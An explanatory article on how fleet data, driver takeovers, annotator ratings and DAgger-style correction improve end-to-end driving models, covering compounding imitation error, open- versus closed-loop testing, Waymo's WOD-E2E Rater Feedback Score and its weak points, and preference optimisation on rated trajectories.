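# Fleet learning and human correction of learned driving models in a limited area

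## How fleet data and human judgement change a driving model

A driving model is a trained system that turns sensor input, mostly camera images, into a planned path and speed for a car. In an end-to-end model, a single network turns that input into a trajectory, which is the set of positions the car should occupy over the next few seconds. Engineers change how such a network yields or turns by changing the examples it trains on, rather than by writing rules. Once cars are on the road, many of the most useful examples come from them. Fleet learning is the practice of retraining one shared model on data from many vehicles and then sending the update to all of them. A recording of bad driving does not show what the car should have done instead, so a person has to supply the better alternative.

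Driverless taxi services usually operate inside a geofence, the mapped boundary within which a service lets its cars drive themselves. The cars pass the same junctions, bus stops and blind driveways every day, so one correction can help many times. How much it helps on streets outside the boundary is much less certain.

### A left turn, from failure to update

In a country that drives on the right, a car turning left at a four-way junction with traffic lights but no green left-turn arrow must choose its own gap in the oncoming traffic. Engineers call this an unprotected left turn. Suppose the car edges forward, hesitates through two adequate gaps and then takes a third that is too short, so that an oncoming van has to brake hard.

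A sudden stop, a passenger's complaint or a takeover can flag a clip. In a takeover, a human driver takes control from the system. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes vehicles that record the 30 seconds before and after every takeover, along with the sensor data, the model's plans and the driver's response. One clip provides little training material, so engineers search the stored driving for similar ones, such as the same junction at dusk or other junctions with the same layout, and include clean passes as well as near misses. The search also shows whether the fault is common enough to deserve attention. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training from the Perspectives of Data* (2026) advises concentrating collection and annotation on the scenarios with the highest marginal return.

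Next, annotators, who label, score or compare driving after the event, watch the clips and judge whether the car should have taken the first gap or stayed put. Hindsight can distort their judgement, since an annotator who has watched the van brake has information that the car lacked. *DriveFoundry* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, describes a correction loop that stores later observations separately from what was available at the moment of decision. Its records also attach several candidate trajectories to each scene, which helps to show whether the model never proposed taking the first gap or proposed it but ranked it below a worse option. More examples of the missing manoeuvre would address the first fault, and better scoring would address the second.

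Each round of retraining in *DriveFoundry* adds the corrected clips to the dataset, replaces the labels they supersede, and trains the model on the corrections together with a sample of older data. The older data are meant to prevent regressions, where an update that improves one behaviour makes another worse. For example, a model retrained only on left turns where waiting was right may start to hesitate at junctions it used to handle well. Ren and colleagues saw a mild regression when they trained their model directly on drivers' takeovers. Its overall success rate in simulated scenes rose, but its success rate in scenes where another car cut in fell slightly. Engineers therefore test the new model on both old and new cases before sending it to the fleet, and use the remaining failures to start the next round.

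In *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey methods for refining a model after its initial training. They find that most work treats takeovers and other failure signals as a fixed dataset for a single round of refinement. They call for a systematic loop in which the refined model goes back to the same kinds of hard cases.

### Why copied driving drifts

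A driving model is usually first trained by imitation learning, in which it learns to reproduce recorded human driving. Let *oᵢ* be what the sensors recorded at moment *i*, *yᵢ* the trajectory the human then drove, and π(*oᵢ*) the trajectory the model plans from the same input. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average difference between *yᵢ* and π(*oᵢ*) over all *N* recorded moments.

Competent drivers enter a junction near the right line and at a sensible angle, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of a car that is half a metre off and pointing the wrong way. This is a weakness for a model trained to imitate them. A slight error puts the car into such a state, where the model has little to imitate, so it errs again and the car moves further from anything in the training data.

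*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading end-to-end models on 269 turns in three photorealistic simulators. Four of the models succeeded on between 86 and 95 per cent of turns when they planned from single recorded frames, but the six passed only 36 per cent on average when they had to drive the turns themselves. The researchers then took two of the six models and a third that they had trained themselves, and rotated the car by four degrees at the junction entry on turns that each model could complete. When the rotation was in the direction to which each model was sensitive, one model failed 3 of 17 turns, another 5 of 27 and the third 14 of 44. Moving the car sideways by five centimetres had almost no effect. The researchers also took 71 turns that models had failed and rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than two degrees, which made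 36 of them succeed.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get, using an earlier theorem by Ross and Bagnell. Divide a drive into *T* decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the model departs from the expert's choice, measured in the states that the expert visits. Write *J*(π) for the model's expected total cost and *J*(π\*) for the expert's. Then

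*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *T*²ε.

The square arises because a first mistake can come at any of the *T* steps and can spoil every step that remains. The theorem allows for this because it assumes nothing about how the model behaves in unfamiliar states.

Suppose the left turn lasts 10 seconds and the model replans ten times a second, so that *T* is 100, and that it departs from the expert's choice once in a thousand decisions, so that ε is 0.001. The bound then allows extra harm equivalent to 100² × 0.001 = 10 wholly bad steps out of the hundred. A car that drove wholly badly at every step from its first mistake onward would average about 4.9 such steps. If the manoeuvre takes twice as long, the bound rises fourfold to 40, and that car's average rises nearly fourfold to 18.8.

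*T* counts decisions, so following each plan for longer before making a new one lowers it. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) notes that researchers often justify long commitments this way. A car looking for a gap in traffic has less freedom to commit for long, because it needs to keep watching the other vehicles.

The *T*² figure is an upper bound that some problems reach, and later theory has revised it both up and down. Errors appear to compound less when a system picks from a short list of discrete actions, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), which cites work suggesting that a different training loss may remove the dependence on *T*. For continuous actions, such as steering, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some problems the error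 grows exponentially with the number of steps, and that longer demonstrations do not help. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) raise the possibility that the deeper cause is a model class that cannot represent the expert's behaviour, more than a shortage of samples. Collecting more miles of good driving from a fleet would fix a shortage of samples, but would do little for a model that cannot represent the behaviour or was never trained on its own mistakes.

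### Labels for the model's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It first trains a model on the expert's driving, then lets the model drive and records the states it reaches. The expert labels each state with the action the model should have taken. DAgger adds these labels to all the earlier data, retrains the model, and repeats the process, finally keeping the version that does best on validation. In early rounds the expert may make some of the driving decisions, so that a poor first model does not fill the dataset with states that a better one would never reach.

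With enough rounds, the bound becomes

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *uT*ε*ₙ* + a constant that does not grow with *T*.

Here ε*ₙ* is the error of the best single model on the states collected over all the rounds, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The more forgiving the task, the smaller *u* is. If *u* is 3 and the error rate stays at 0.001, the term that grows with *T* is 3 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.3 for the ten-second turn and 0.6 for one twice as long, compared with 10 and 40 before.

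The guarantee depends on several conditions. The expert must be able to label every state the model reaches, and the number of rounds must grow nearly in proportion to *uT*. Some model in the class must fit the collected labels well, which is harder than fitting clean driving alone, so keeping ε*ₙ* at 0.001 was optimistic. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, which the training of deep networks does not generally have, so for a modern driving model the theorem is only a guide to what data to gather. The value of *u* may also be large, because even an expert may have no good move left once the turning car is across the van's path. In the worst case, *u* grows with *T* and the advantage over plain imitation disappears.

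In the original DAgger experiment, a simple steering controller learned to drive a video game kart around a floating track it could fall off. Adding more laps by a human player did not improve the controller, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. The controller trained and raced on the same track, so the result closely resembles learning a single route but does not show how it would perform on other routes.

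Gao and colleagues recently retrained 5 per cent of the parameters in an open-source lane-keeping model that was not designed for turns at junctions. Training on recorded driving raised its pass rate on one simulator's turns from 19 to 51 per cent, and a DAgger stage then raised it to 76. On two other simulators, where they did no training, the rate rose from 11 to 56 per cent and from 3 to 47. Leaving out the samples from the model's own states lowered the pass rate by between 9 and 15 percentage points on each of the three simulators. Software produced the labels by drawing a path back to the line that a human driver had kept, so the results support training on the model's own states but do not measure the quality of annotators' judgement.

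In a follow-up in the same study, the team deliberately pushed the car off its line and trained the model to return. The model then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without the new data, but it did not complete more turns when driving unaided. Recovering from an artificial push was apparently a different skill from correcting its own drift. This finding comes from one model, and most variants were trained only once.

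### What a person can contribute

DAgger treats the expert's answers as correct. Real services get answers from people in four different positions, and those answers are not interchangeable.

A demonstration is a recording of a person driving. It captures the complete trajectory, including when the driver braked, and takes little extra work to collect if people already drive the cars. But it covers only situations that human drivers get into, and shows only one acceptable response to each. For example, if the driver waited for the second gap in traffic, imitation learning penalises a model that would have taken the first one safely.

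A takeover starts from a state that the model itself produced. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) built *HG-DAgger* around takeovers because they found fault with how DAgger uses people. Someone who turns a steering wheel that does not move the car gets no feedback and gives poor labels. If control switches rapidly between person and model, the wheel seems to lag and the person overcorrects. In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the model drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes full control, steers back to safety and returns control to the model. Only the recovery enters the training data.

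Kelly and colleagues tried this on a real car that wove between simulated parked vehicles. In a short test, the resulting model had no collisions and never left the road. Ordinary DAgger had one collision and one road departure, and plain imitation had one collision and six departures. Kelly and colleagues consider these counts too small to support statistical conclusions. Takeovers may also have a second use, since a driver steps in when the car's behaviour is no longer tolerable. In simulation, the team trained several networks side by side, used the spread of their outputs to measure uncertainty, and set a threshold from the uncertainty recorded when people stepped in. Drives that began above the threshold had a collision rate 12 times as high as those that began below it. A fleet could use a similar signal to flag clips.

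Learning from takeovers requires an alert person in the driving seat, and Kelly and colleagues rule the method out where people cannot recognise danger and react quickly. Ren and colleagues point out that drivers often step in late, or when the model's plan was reasonable, so copying them can teach the model to respond late or discourage it from making a sound manoeuvre. A takeover is good evidence that something bothered the driver, but deciding what the car should have done, and when, may need a second judgement.

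Annotators can give that judgement at a desk, with no one at risk, and about trajectories that nobody drove. They also catch problems that measuring distance from a human path misses. Yang and colleagues give the example of two trajectories equally close to the human's, one smooth and the other full of needless braking. The scoring scheme in *DriveFoundry* checks each trajectory for problems with safety, comfort, efficiency, compliance with rules and following the route. Annotators can also pick the better of two trajectories for the same scene, and preference optimisation trains a model on such pairs. However, each clip takes paid time, and annotators disagree. They also have to guess, because nobody knows how the van would have responded to a trajectory that the car never drove.

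In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises a driverless car. When the car's software cannot interpret a scene, the car slows or stops and sends images to the assistant, who answers a narrow question, such as whether cones close the lane or whether the car may cross a solid line to pass a parked lorry. The answer gives the correct interpretation of the scene, but seldom the steering or speed that should follow. Logging the answers costs little, but staffing the service is expensive because someone must be free to respond while traffic waits. The car sends no request when its software is confident but wrong, as when it turns briskly into too short a gap, so these errors do not appear in the log of remote answers.

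### Why a small area repeats itself

Inside a geofence, all four kinds of input accumulate at the same places. A fleet might make 3,000 unprotected left turns a day, 50 at each of 60 junctions. If a hedge at one junction hides oncoming cyclists and the model misjudges the turn there once in 500 passes, the fault shows up about every ten days. If the same number of turns were spread over 600 junctions, it would show up about every hundred days, by which time the hedge may have been cut or the model replaced. Driving the same few streets often also lets engineers record the same corner in rain, in low sun and at school closing time, and check a fix within days.

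Some hazards, such as a mattress on the carriageway or a driver going the wrong way, are not tied to a particular place. They belong to the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. A fleet meets these roughly in proportion to the miles it drives, so keeping it within a small area does not make it encounter them sooner.

DAgger's guarantee applies to the states a model reaches in the setting where the expert labelled them. A geofence keeps much of that setting constant, apart from roadworks and seasonal changes. Extending the geofence adds places with no expert labels, which the existing guarantee does not cover.

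### Testing without and with consequences

An open-loop test compares the model's planned trajectories with recorded or rated ones, but the plans do not affect the scene. For the left turn, engineers feed the updated model the frames of the failed clip and inspect its plan at each one. A plan to wait where the old model went is encouraging, but the next frame still shows the view from a car that went. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in simulation or on the road, so its actions affect what happens next.

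Some simulators, such as *DriveE2E* (2025), fall in between. It renders new views from the tested car's current position, while the surrounding traffic replays its recorded movements. This keeps the traffic realistic and the test repeatable, but the other vehicles don't react to the tested car, even when it is in their path. That is a serious limitation for testing a manoeuvre that depends on how other drivers respond.

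Open-loop and closed-loop tests often disagree, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this to how they work. Open-loop scores measure the model in the states the expert reached, often penalise valid alternatives, and typically leave out the reactions of other road users. Closed-loop scores depend on the simulator's physics and on the controller that converts a plan into steering. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) also attributes the disagreement to training, because a model that imitates recordings gets no feedback on how its manoeuvres turn out.

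Engineers keep using open-loop tests because they are fast and repeatable, whereas a closed-loop run can take hours per model and give different results each time. How well open-loop tests predict closed-loop performance depends on what they measure. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published scores. Across seven models, distance from the human trajectory had a rank correlation of −0.36 with closed-loop performance, where −1 would mean that the closer model always drove better. With so few models, that is indistinguishable from chance. An open-loop score that also checks for collisions, leaving the road and progress had a correlation of 0.90 across eight models. But a car that waits forever at a left turn looks safe in every frame, and one very cautious model fell from third place to fifth when it had to complete routes and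 was penalised for slowness.

The correlation of 0.90 is compatible with the failed turns in *LaWanle*, although both studies used versions of the same open-loop benchmark. Wang and colleagues ranked overall scores across models of very different quality. Gao and colleagues looked at one manoeuvre among models whose open-loop scores lay within about three points of each other, and found pass rates from 9 to 68 per cent. They also found that closed-loop results transfer poorly between simulators. Models passed 64 per cent of turns on the simulator on which their developers had trained them or reported results, and 36 per cent on the other two. They recommend reporting success for each manoeuvre beside the overall score. For the junction without an arrow, that means counting completed left turns, including some at junctions not used in the retraining.

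## Waymo's human-scored trajectories for rare road situations

Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published a dataset in which annotators score three different responses to the same moment, whereas a recorded drive shows only one. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes this dataset, the Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving. It contains 4,021 segments of unusual situations, such as a deer on the road at night, a rider who has fallen off a scooter, and a car coming the wrong way at 70 miles an hour.

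Waymo released the dataset for research and licenses it for non-commercial use only. A model under test receives images from eight cameras covering all directions, the car's movement over the previous 4 seconds, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It must then give the car's position at every quarter of a second for the next 5 seconds. Waymo's own cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras, according to the outline of the company's foundation model in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026). The dataset is a detailed public example of turning human judgement into a number, but Xu and colleagues do not say that Waymo trains its service on these scores or uses them for the Critic, the learned model with which Waymo judges its own cars' driving.

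### Finding the rare situations

Waymo used rules to search its driving logs for 11 categories of rare situations. The rules relied on labels that software had already attached to the logs, including the tracks of other road users, map features and predicted movements. For the Spotlight category, Waymo also used Gemini, Google's multimodal language model, to look for specific unusual objects.

| Category | Examples of what the search looked for |
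|---|---|
| Construction | Closures that change the route; people in uniform directing traffic |
| Intersection | Unprotected turns with poor visibility; other drivers breaking the rules at traffic lights |
| Pedestrians | People crossing behind an obstruction or in bad weather; unexpected behaviour |
| Cyclists | A cyclist losing control nearby; a group of cyclists |
| Multi-lane manoeuvres | Changing lanes to pass a blocked vehicle; merging on a freeway |
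| Single-lane manoeuvres | Overtaking on a narrow road; a vehicle with an open door |
| Cut-ins | An oncoming vehicle crossing the car's path; a neighbour cutting in aggressively |
| Foreign object debris | Animals, large boxes, broken glass, flooded roads |
| Special vehicles | Emergency vehicles that block the road or require the car to pull over |
| Spotlight | Challenging scenes that people selected by hand |
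| Others | Scenes that fit none of the other categories |

To estimate how rare such driving is, Waymo ran the search on 6,391,012 miles of recent logs. It returned 6,888 miles, about 0.1 per cent. Reviewers kept about 30 per cent of the results, reducing the share to 0.03 per cent. The page for a 2025 contest on the dataset, Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives 0.003 per cent, but the mileages support 0.03 per cent. Both figures are estimates of the share of driving that passed Waymo's own filters, so they depend on how broadly the company defined its categories.

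Xu and colleagues give the dataset's total length as about 12 hours, but 4,021 segments of 20 seconds would last about 22 hours. The 2,037 training segments alone would last about 11 hours.

The team also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to use front-camera images to rate how rare the scenes were in this and other public driving datasets. Waymo's dataset scored well above the others, with its rarest tenth of scenes averaging about 93 out of 100. The check was not fully independent, because Gemini had helped find some of the scenes.

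Most segments come from three cities, which Waymo identifies only by letters. The remaining cities appear only in the test set, to test how well a model generalises. A taxi service faces a similar problem when it extends its geofence. However, the leaderboard averages results over the 11 categories rather than over cities, so a published score does not show how a model did in the unfamiliar cities.

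### Choosing what to score

Annotators watch a whole segment and work out what decision the situation required. They then mark a critical frame, the earliest one in which the cameras clearly show the problem, and write down why they chose it. Waymo tells them to pick a frame in which the car has already begun to respond, for instance by starting to brake, so that the car's earlier motion doesn't bias a model's reaction. As a result, the motion history that every model receives as input may already contain the start of the response. That response is not always a human driver's, because the recordings mix manual and autonomous driving without marking which is which, according to Waymo's *End-to-End Driving*.

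A prediction model such as Wayformer, which forecasts how road users will move, then generates up to 64 candidate trajectories for the critical frame. Software groups them by driving decision, such as braking or changing lane, and selects a varied set, usually fewer than 12. Annotators choose three of these to score. At least one must show appropriate driving, and the other two should show different responses that may be worse.

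This saves annotators from drawing trajectories by hand, but they can score only the trajectories the prediction model generates. Wayformer works from detected objects, map features and predicted movements. If the software has not properly detected a flock of birds or a sheet of metal, the best way round it may not be among the candidates.

### The scoring rubric

Each of the three trajectories starts with 10 points, and annotators deduct points for faults of five kinds:

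- **Safety** (2 points): a collision, a near miss or another unsafe condition.
- **Legality** (2 points): a breach of traffic law, including the rules on emergency vehicles.
- **Reaction time** (2 points): a late response to events.
- **Braking** (1 point): unnecessary, sudden or overly cautious braking.
- **Efficiency** (1 point): hesitation, needless lane changes or overreaction to something distant or irrelevant.

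The deductions add up, so a trajectory with one fault of each kind keeps 2 points. Taken literally, the rubric gives 8 points to a trajectory whose only fault is a collision, the same as one that brakes needlessly and then hesitates. A collision after a late reaction would score 6, which Xu and colleagues describe as the minimum for a safe and feasible trajectory. Annotators may deduct more when several faults occur together, so real collisions probably score lower, but the annotator decides how much lower.

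In the published ratings, the best of the three trajectories always scored at least 6. The scores of the other two varied much more, and many of the lowest-ranked trajectories scored below 6. Waymo wanted this spread because scores for bad driving show the limit of acceptable driving.

Annotators can move back and forth through the 20 seconds and see where each candidate would have put the car relative to other road users. This lets them spot collisions that a single frame wouldn't show, but it also means they score the candidates knowing what happened later. The other road users move as recorded, whatever the candidate does.

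Waymo has not published how often its annotators agree, so it is hard to know whether a one-point difference between two trajectories' scores is meaningful. Results from other datasets suggest that disagreement could be substantial. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), three people rated activations of an emergency braking system, and all three gave the same rating in a little over two-thirds of cases. They saw only replays from above, and the researchers expected camera views, which Waymo's annotators have, to improve agreement. For *CoLT-Drive* (2026), three annotators listed the acceptable combinations of speed and lane for each scene. They agreed less often about road hazards, where slowing down in lane and steering around the object could both be reasonable. Waymo's dataset consists largely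 of situations like these. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* says that such ratings also depend on the instructions annotators receive and on how the scene is presented.

### From three ratings to a score for any plan

A model's plan will rarely match one of the three rated trajectories exactly, so Waymo's Rater Feedback Score compares their positions at 3 and 5 seconds. Each rated trajectory has a rectangular trust region around its position at each of those times, and a plan inside the region receives that trajectory's rating.

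At full size, the region extends 1.0 metre to each side and 4.0 metres forwards and backwards at 3 seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. Waymo made the regions long because depth estimates from cameras are imprecise. The regions are full size when the car's starting speed is 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h) or more, and shrink steadily at lower speeds to half size at 1.4 metres per second.

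Let *s* be the annotators' score for a rated trajectory. Divide the plan's sideways distance from that trajectory by the sideways limit, and its lengthwise distance by the lengthwise limit, and let *d* be the larger result. The plan's score at that time is then

*s*, if *d* is 1 or less;

*s* × 0.1^(*d* − 1), if *d* is more than 1.

Outside the region, the score falls tenfold each time *d* rises by 1. The metric averages the results for 3 and 5 seconds, with a floor of 4 for plans far from every rated trajectory. A model's overall score is the average of its 11 category scores, so a small category counts as much as a large one.

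Suppose a car is moving at 6.2 metres per second, about 22 km/h, when a scooter rider falls in its lane. At this speed the regions are three-quarters of their full size, with limits of 0.75 metres sideways and 3.0 metres lengthwise at 3 seconds, and 1.35 and 5.4 metres at 5 seconds. Annotators have given a score of 10 to a gentle stop 4 metres short of the rider, 6 to a swerve into the next lane, and 2 to squeezing past at full speed with two wheels on the pavement.

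One plan brakes slightly harder than the top-rated trajectory and is 1.2 metres behind it at 3 seconds (*d* = 0.4) and 2 metres behind at 5 seconds (*d* = 0.37). The plan is inside the region at both times, so it scores 10.

Another plan brakes even harder and is outside the region at 3 seconds, when it is 3.9 metres behind. *d* is then 1.3, which gives a score of 10 × 0.1^0.3, or about 5.0. At 5 seconds the plan is 4.9 metres behind and *d* is about 0.9, which gives 10. The plan's overall score is the average, 7.5.

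A third plan keeps its speed and drives straight over the rider. It ends up far ahead of the top-rated trajectory and 2 metres to the side of the one that squeezes past, so the formula gives it less than 1 point. The minimum score raises this to 4.

### When a dangerous plan scores well

The plan that drives over the rider can score higher than the plan that squeezes past, depending on which description of the floor is right. According to the contest page, the floor applies only to plans outside every trust region. A plan that follows the 2-point trajectory exactly would then score 2, while the one that hits the rider would score 4. Xu and colleagues apply the floor to all plans, so both plans would score 4. Other researchers who use the benchmark give its range as 4 to 10, which fits Xu and colleagues' description. Even under that description, the score does not distinguish these two plans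 from each other, or from a sensible response that resembles none of the three rated trajectories.

The descriptions also differ on which rated trajectory determines a plan's score. Xu and colleagues calculate a score from each rated trajectory and keep the highest. The contest page uses only the closest trajectory, as does the formula in *NTR* (2026), which presents a model tested on the dataset. If a plan lies where the regions of a 10-point and a 5-point trajectory overlap, but is closer to the 5-point trajectory, it scores 10 under the first rule and 5 under the second.

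Under every version, the trust regions are large enough that a plan can hit someone and still get the top score. Suppose a plan brakes too gently for the fallen rider, and is 2 metres ahead of the top-rated trajectory at 3 seconds and 5 metres ahead at 5 seconds. Both distances are within the limits, so the plan scores 10. But the top-rated trajectory stops only 4 metres short of the rider, so this plan has already hit them. The plan that braked hardest stopped almost 9 metres short and scored 7.5. The formula also ignores everything the car does before 3 seconds and between 3 and 5 seconds.

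These examples were constructed to expose the formula's weak points and do not show how often real models benefit from them. Rating more trajectories per scene would help with sensible responses that currently receive the floor score. The gentle braking example would need a different fix, such as a shorter trust region near a person or a separate collision check.

### The check in simulation

The supplement to *WOD-E2E* compares the ratings with results from Waymax, Waymo's driving simulator. The researchers made the simulated car follow the rated trajectories while other road users reacted to it. They measured collisions, progress, and whether the car left the road, left its route or drove the wrong way. In 82 per cent of cases, the trajectory with the highest Rater Feedback Score also did best on these closed-loop measures.

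The researchers ran the same comparison with average displacement error, the usual measure of distance between trajectories. It averages the distance between a plan's positions and those of a reference trajectory, usually the recorded drive, at matching times. The trajectory with the lowest error was the best on the closed-loop measures in 51 per cent of cases, compared with the 33 per cent expected from picking one of three trajectories at random.

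This is good evidence that annotators can tell which of several responses will succeed when other road users react, and that they do so better than a measure of distance. It is much weaker evidence about the score a model receives. Because the car followed rated trajectories exactly, *d* was always zero and the Rater Feedback Score equalled the annotators' rating. The experiment therefore did not test the trust regions, the decay or the floor, which cause the problem in the scooter example.

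The experiment also did not have a model drive the car, so it could not reveal drift over successive plans. The three trajectories were chosen to differ, which makes the best one easier to identify than the better of two similar plans from leading models. This experiment is not enough to support the supplement's description of the score as "a reliable proxy for closed-loop safety". Yang and colleagues treat open-loop scores, including this one, as auxiliary indicators.

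The case against average displacement error is stronger. Xu and colleagues found only a loose relationship between it and the Rater Feedback Score across 19 leaderboard entries. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, give a closed-loop example from a different simulator, using Alpamayo 1.5, an Nvidia model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a trajectory. When they removed the written reasoning, the plans moved closer to the recorded drives, and an error measure derived from displacement fell by 3.3 per cent. But when the model drove in the simulator, it passed 243 of 300 scenes without the reasoning and 252 with it. They ran each scene only once, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

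### Baseline and leading scores

Xu and colleagues first checked that the score rises with changes that ought to improve driving. On an internal test set, their starting model scored 7.14. Training on the new dataset raised this to 7.22, adding more cameras raised it to 7.30, and sampling several answers raised it to 7.39. Their public baseline is a simplified model built on Gemini, with no training on Waymo's internal driving data. Swin-Trajectory, a small model that predicts positions directly from three front cameras, scored 7.54, slightly above the baseline.

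*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) had the top score in the 2025 contest with a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. Waymo's *Challenges* lists no formal contest for 2026, but the leaderboard remains open and scores have kept rising. The vision-language model in *DriveMA* (2026) states its intended manoeuvre in a form that software can check against its trajectory. Seo and Joa left Alpamayo 1.5 unchanged and trained a small controller to adjust how strongly its written reasoning influences each plan. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller model that evaluates each candidate trajectory from the parts of the camera images that show where the car would drive.

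| Driving | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| General vision-language model, no driving training | 5.59 | |
| Rowe and colleagues, Japanese driving only | 7.74 | |
| Rowe and colleagues, before reinforcement learning | 8.12 | 7.91 |
| Rowe and colleagues, final model | | 7.99 |
| *DriveMA* | | 8.08 |
| Sun and colleagues | | 8.11 |
| Seo and Joa | 8.30 (358 frames) | 8.14 |
| The recorded drive | 8.13 | |

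Seo and Joa's 8.14 is the highest published score, but its lead over *GGDriver*, about 0.025 points before rounding, is too small to mean much. If scores for single scenes have a standard deviation of 2 points, chance would typically shift an average over the 1,505 test scenes by about 0.05.

The best models now score about as high as the recorded drives, but that does not mean they drive as well. The recorded drives were scored on the validation set and the leading models on the test set, which seems to be harder. More importantly, the models were scored on only one 5-second plan per scene, which they never carried out. The recorded drives' score of 8.13 also shows a limit of the scoring method, since even the car's actual path often fails to match a trajectory rated 9 or 10.

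A model can also score well on average and still be weak in some categories. The smaller version of *DriveMA* scored 8.06 overall but 7.25 on the hand-picked Spotlight scenes. *GGDriver* scored 8.77 in construction zones and 7.85 around cyclists.

Some of the gains come from training on the ratings. Waymo has released ratings only for the 479 validation scenes, which have 1,437 scored trajectories. Rowe and colleagues used the Rater Feedback Score on those scenes as the reward in reinforcement learning, which raised their test score from 7.91 to 7.99. The VL-DPO method also trains on these ratings. A model trained on them may learn the scoring formula's tolerances along with the annotators' judgement. In the scooter example, using the Rater Feedback Score as the reward would give full marks to the plan that hits the rider.

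The results of Rowe and colleagues also give evidence of how well driving skill carries over to new places. Their model scored 7.74 on Waymo's scenes after training only on ordinary driving in Japan, where traffic keeps to the left. Adding Waymo's training segments raised this to 8.12, so most of the improvement over an untrained model came without any local examples. On the test set, which includes cities absent from the training data, the same model scored 7.91. New cities, harder scenes or different choices by annotators may each explain part of that drop, and separating these causes would require scores for each city.

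## Training a driving model on preferred trajectories

Annotators' scores improve the driving only once training has made the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring trajectory. In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of doing this with Waymo's dataset of rare situations. They trained a model to imitate the trajectory that annotators had rated highest, then added training on preference pairs, which are two trajectories for the same scene with one marked as better. In the main experiment, Gemini rather than a person chose the better trajectory.

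### A driving model built like a language model

The starting model follows the design of Waymo's *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023). MotionLM gives a probability to each possible next movement, much as a language model does for each possible next word. The movements, called tokens, come from a fixed vocabulary, and a sequence of them makes up a trajectory. Training raises the probability of the movements that road users made in the recordings.

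The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If three steps have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the trajectory has a probability of 0.1. Preference training depends on this calculation because it uses the probability the model assigns to any given trajectory, including one the model would not have chosen.

Xu, Jerfel and colleagues first trained their version on Waymo's internal data to predict the movements of the car and its seven nearest neighbours together. The model's input is a map of the lanes, the state of the traffic lights and the tracks of other road users, which Waymo's software had extracted, so it is not an end-to-end model. For each scene it produces 12 candidate trajectories for the car.

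### Imitating the top-rated trajectory

The team then fine-tuned the model on the trajectory that annotators had rated highest of the three in each scene. This is ordinary imitation learning, except that the target is the preferred trajectory instead of the recorded drive.

The Rater Feedback Score rose from 7.08 to 7.86 when averaged over the 12 candidates, and from 7.29 to 7.84 for the most central candidate alone. The average distance from the top-rated trajectory fell from 3.19 to 3.07 metres. However, the paper's ablation results list the starting model's average distance as 3.11 metres, which would make the improvement very small.

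Some of the rise in score may have come from training on rare scenes rather than from the preferred trajectories. To separate the two effects, the team would have needed to fine-tune another version of the model on the recorded drives from the same scenes, but they don't report doing so.

The source of the training ratings is also unclear. The experiment used 2,037 scenes for training and 479 for validation, but Xu, Lin and colleagues released ratings only for the validation scenes. Five of the six *VL-DPO* authors work at Waymo, so they may have had unreleased ratings for the training scenes, which would fit their description of the test ratings as held out. If they used the released ratings for both training and testing, the scores would partly reflect memorisation.

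### From a preference to a training loss

Imitating only the best trajectory discards the information that the others were worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for language models that learns from both the preferred and the rejected response. Earlier methods first trained a separate reward model to predict people's preferences, then used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces these two steps with training on a single loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce.

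Let *o* be the scene, *y*⁺ the preferred trajectory and *y*⁻ the rejected one. Assume that the judge attaches a reward *r*(*o*, *y*) to each trajectory, which nobody observes directly. The method relies on a standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that the judge prefers *y*⁺ = σ(*r*(*o*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*o*, *y*⁻)).

The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability. If two trajectories are equally good, each is equally likely to be chosen, since σ(0) = 0.5. A larger gap between them makes the choice more predictable.

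The trained model should earn a high reward while staying close to the starting model, because the judge's preferences are known only for trajectories like the ones compared. Rafailov and colleagues maximise the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A larger β keeps the two models closer together.

Write π₀(*y* | *o*) for the probability that the starting model gives a trajectory, and π′(*y* | *o*) for the probability under the model that strikes the best balance. That model has a known form:

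π′(*y* | *o*) = π₀(*y* | *o*) × e^(*r*(*o*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*o*).

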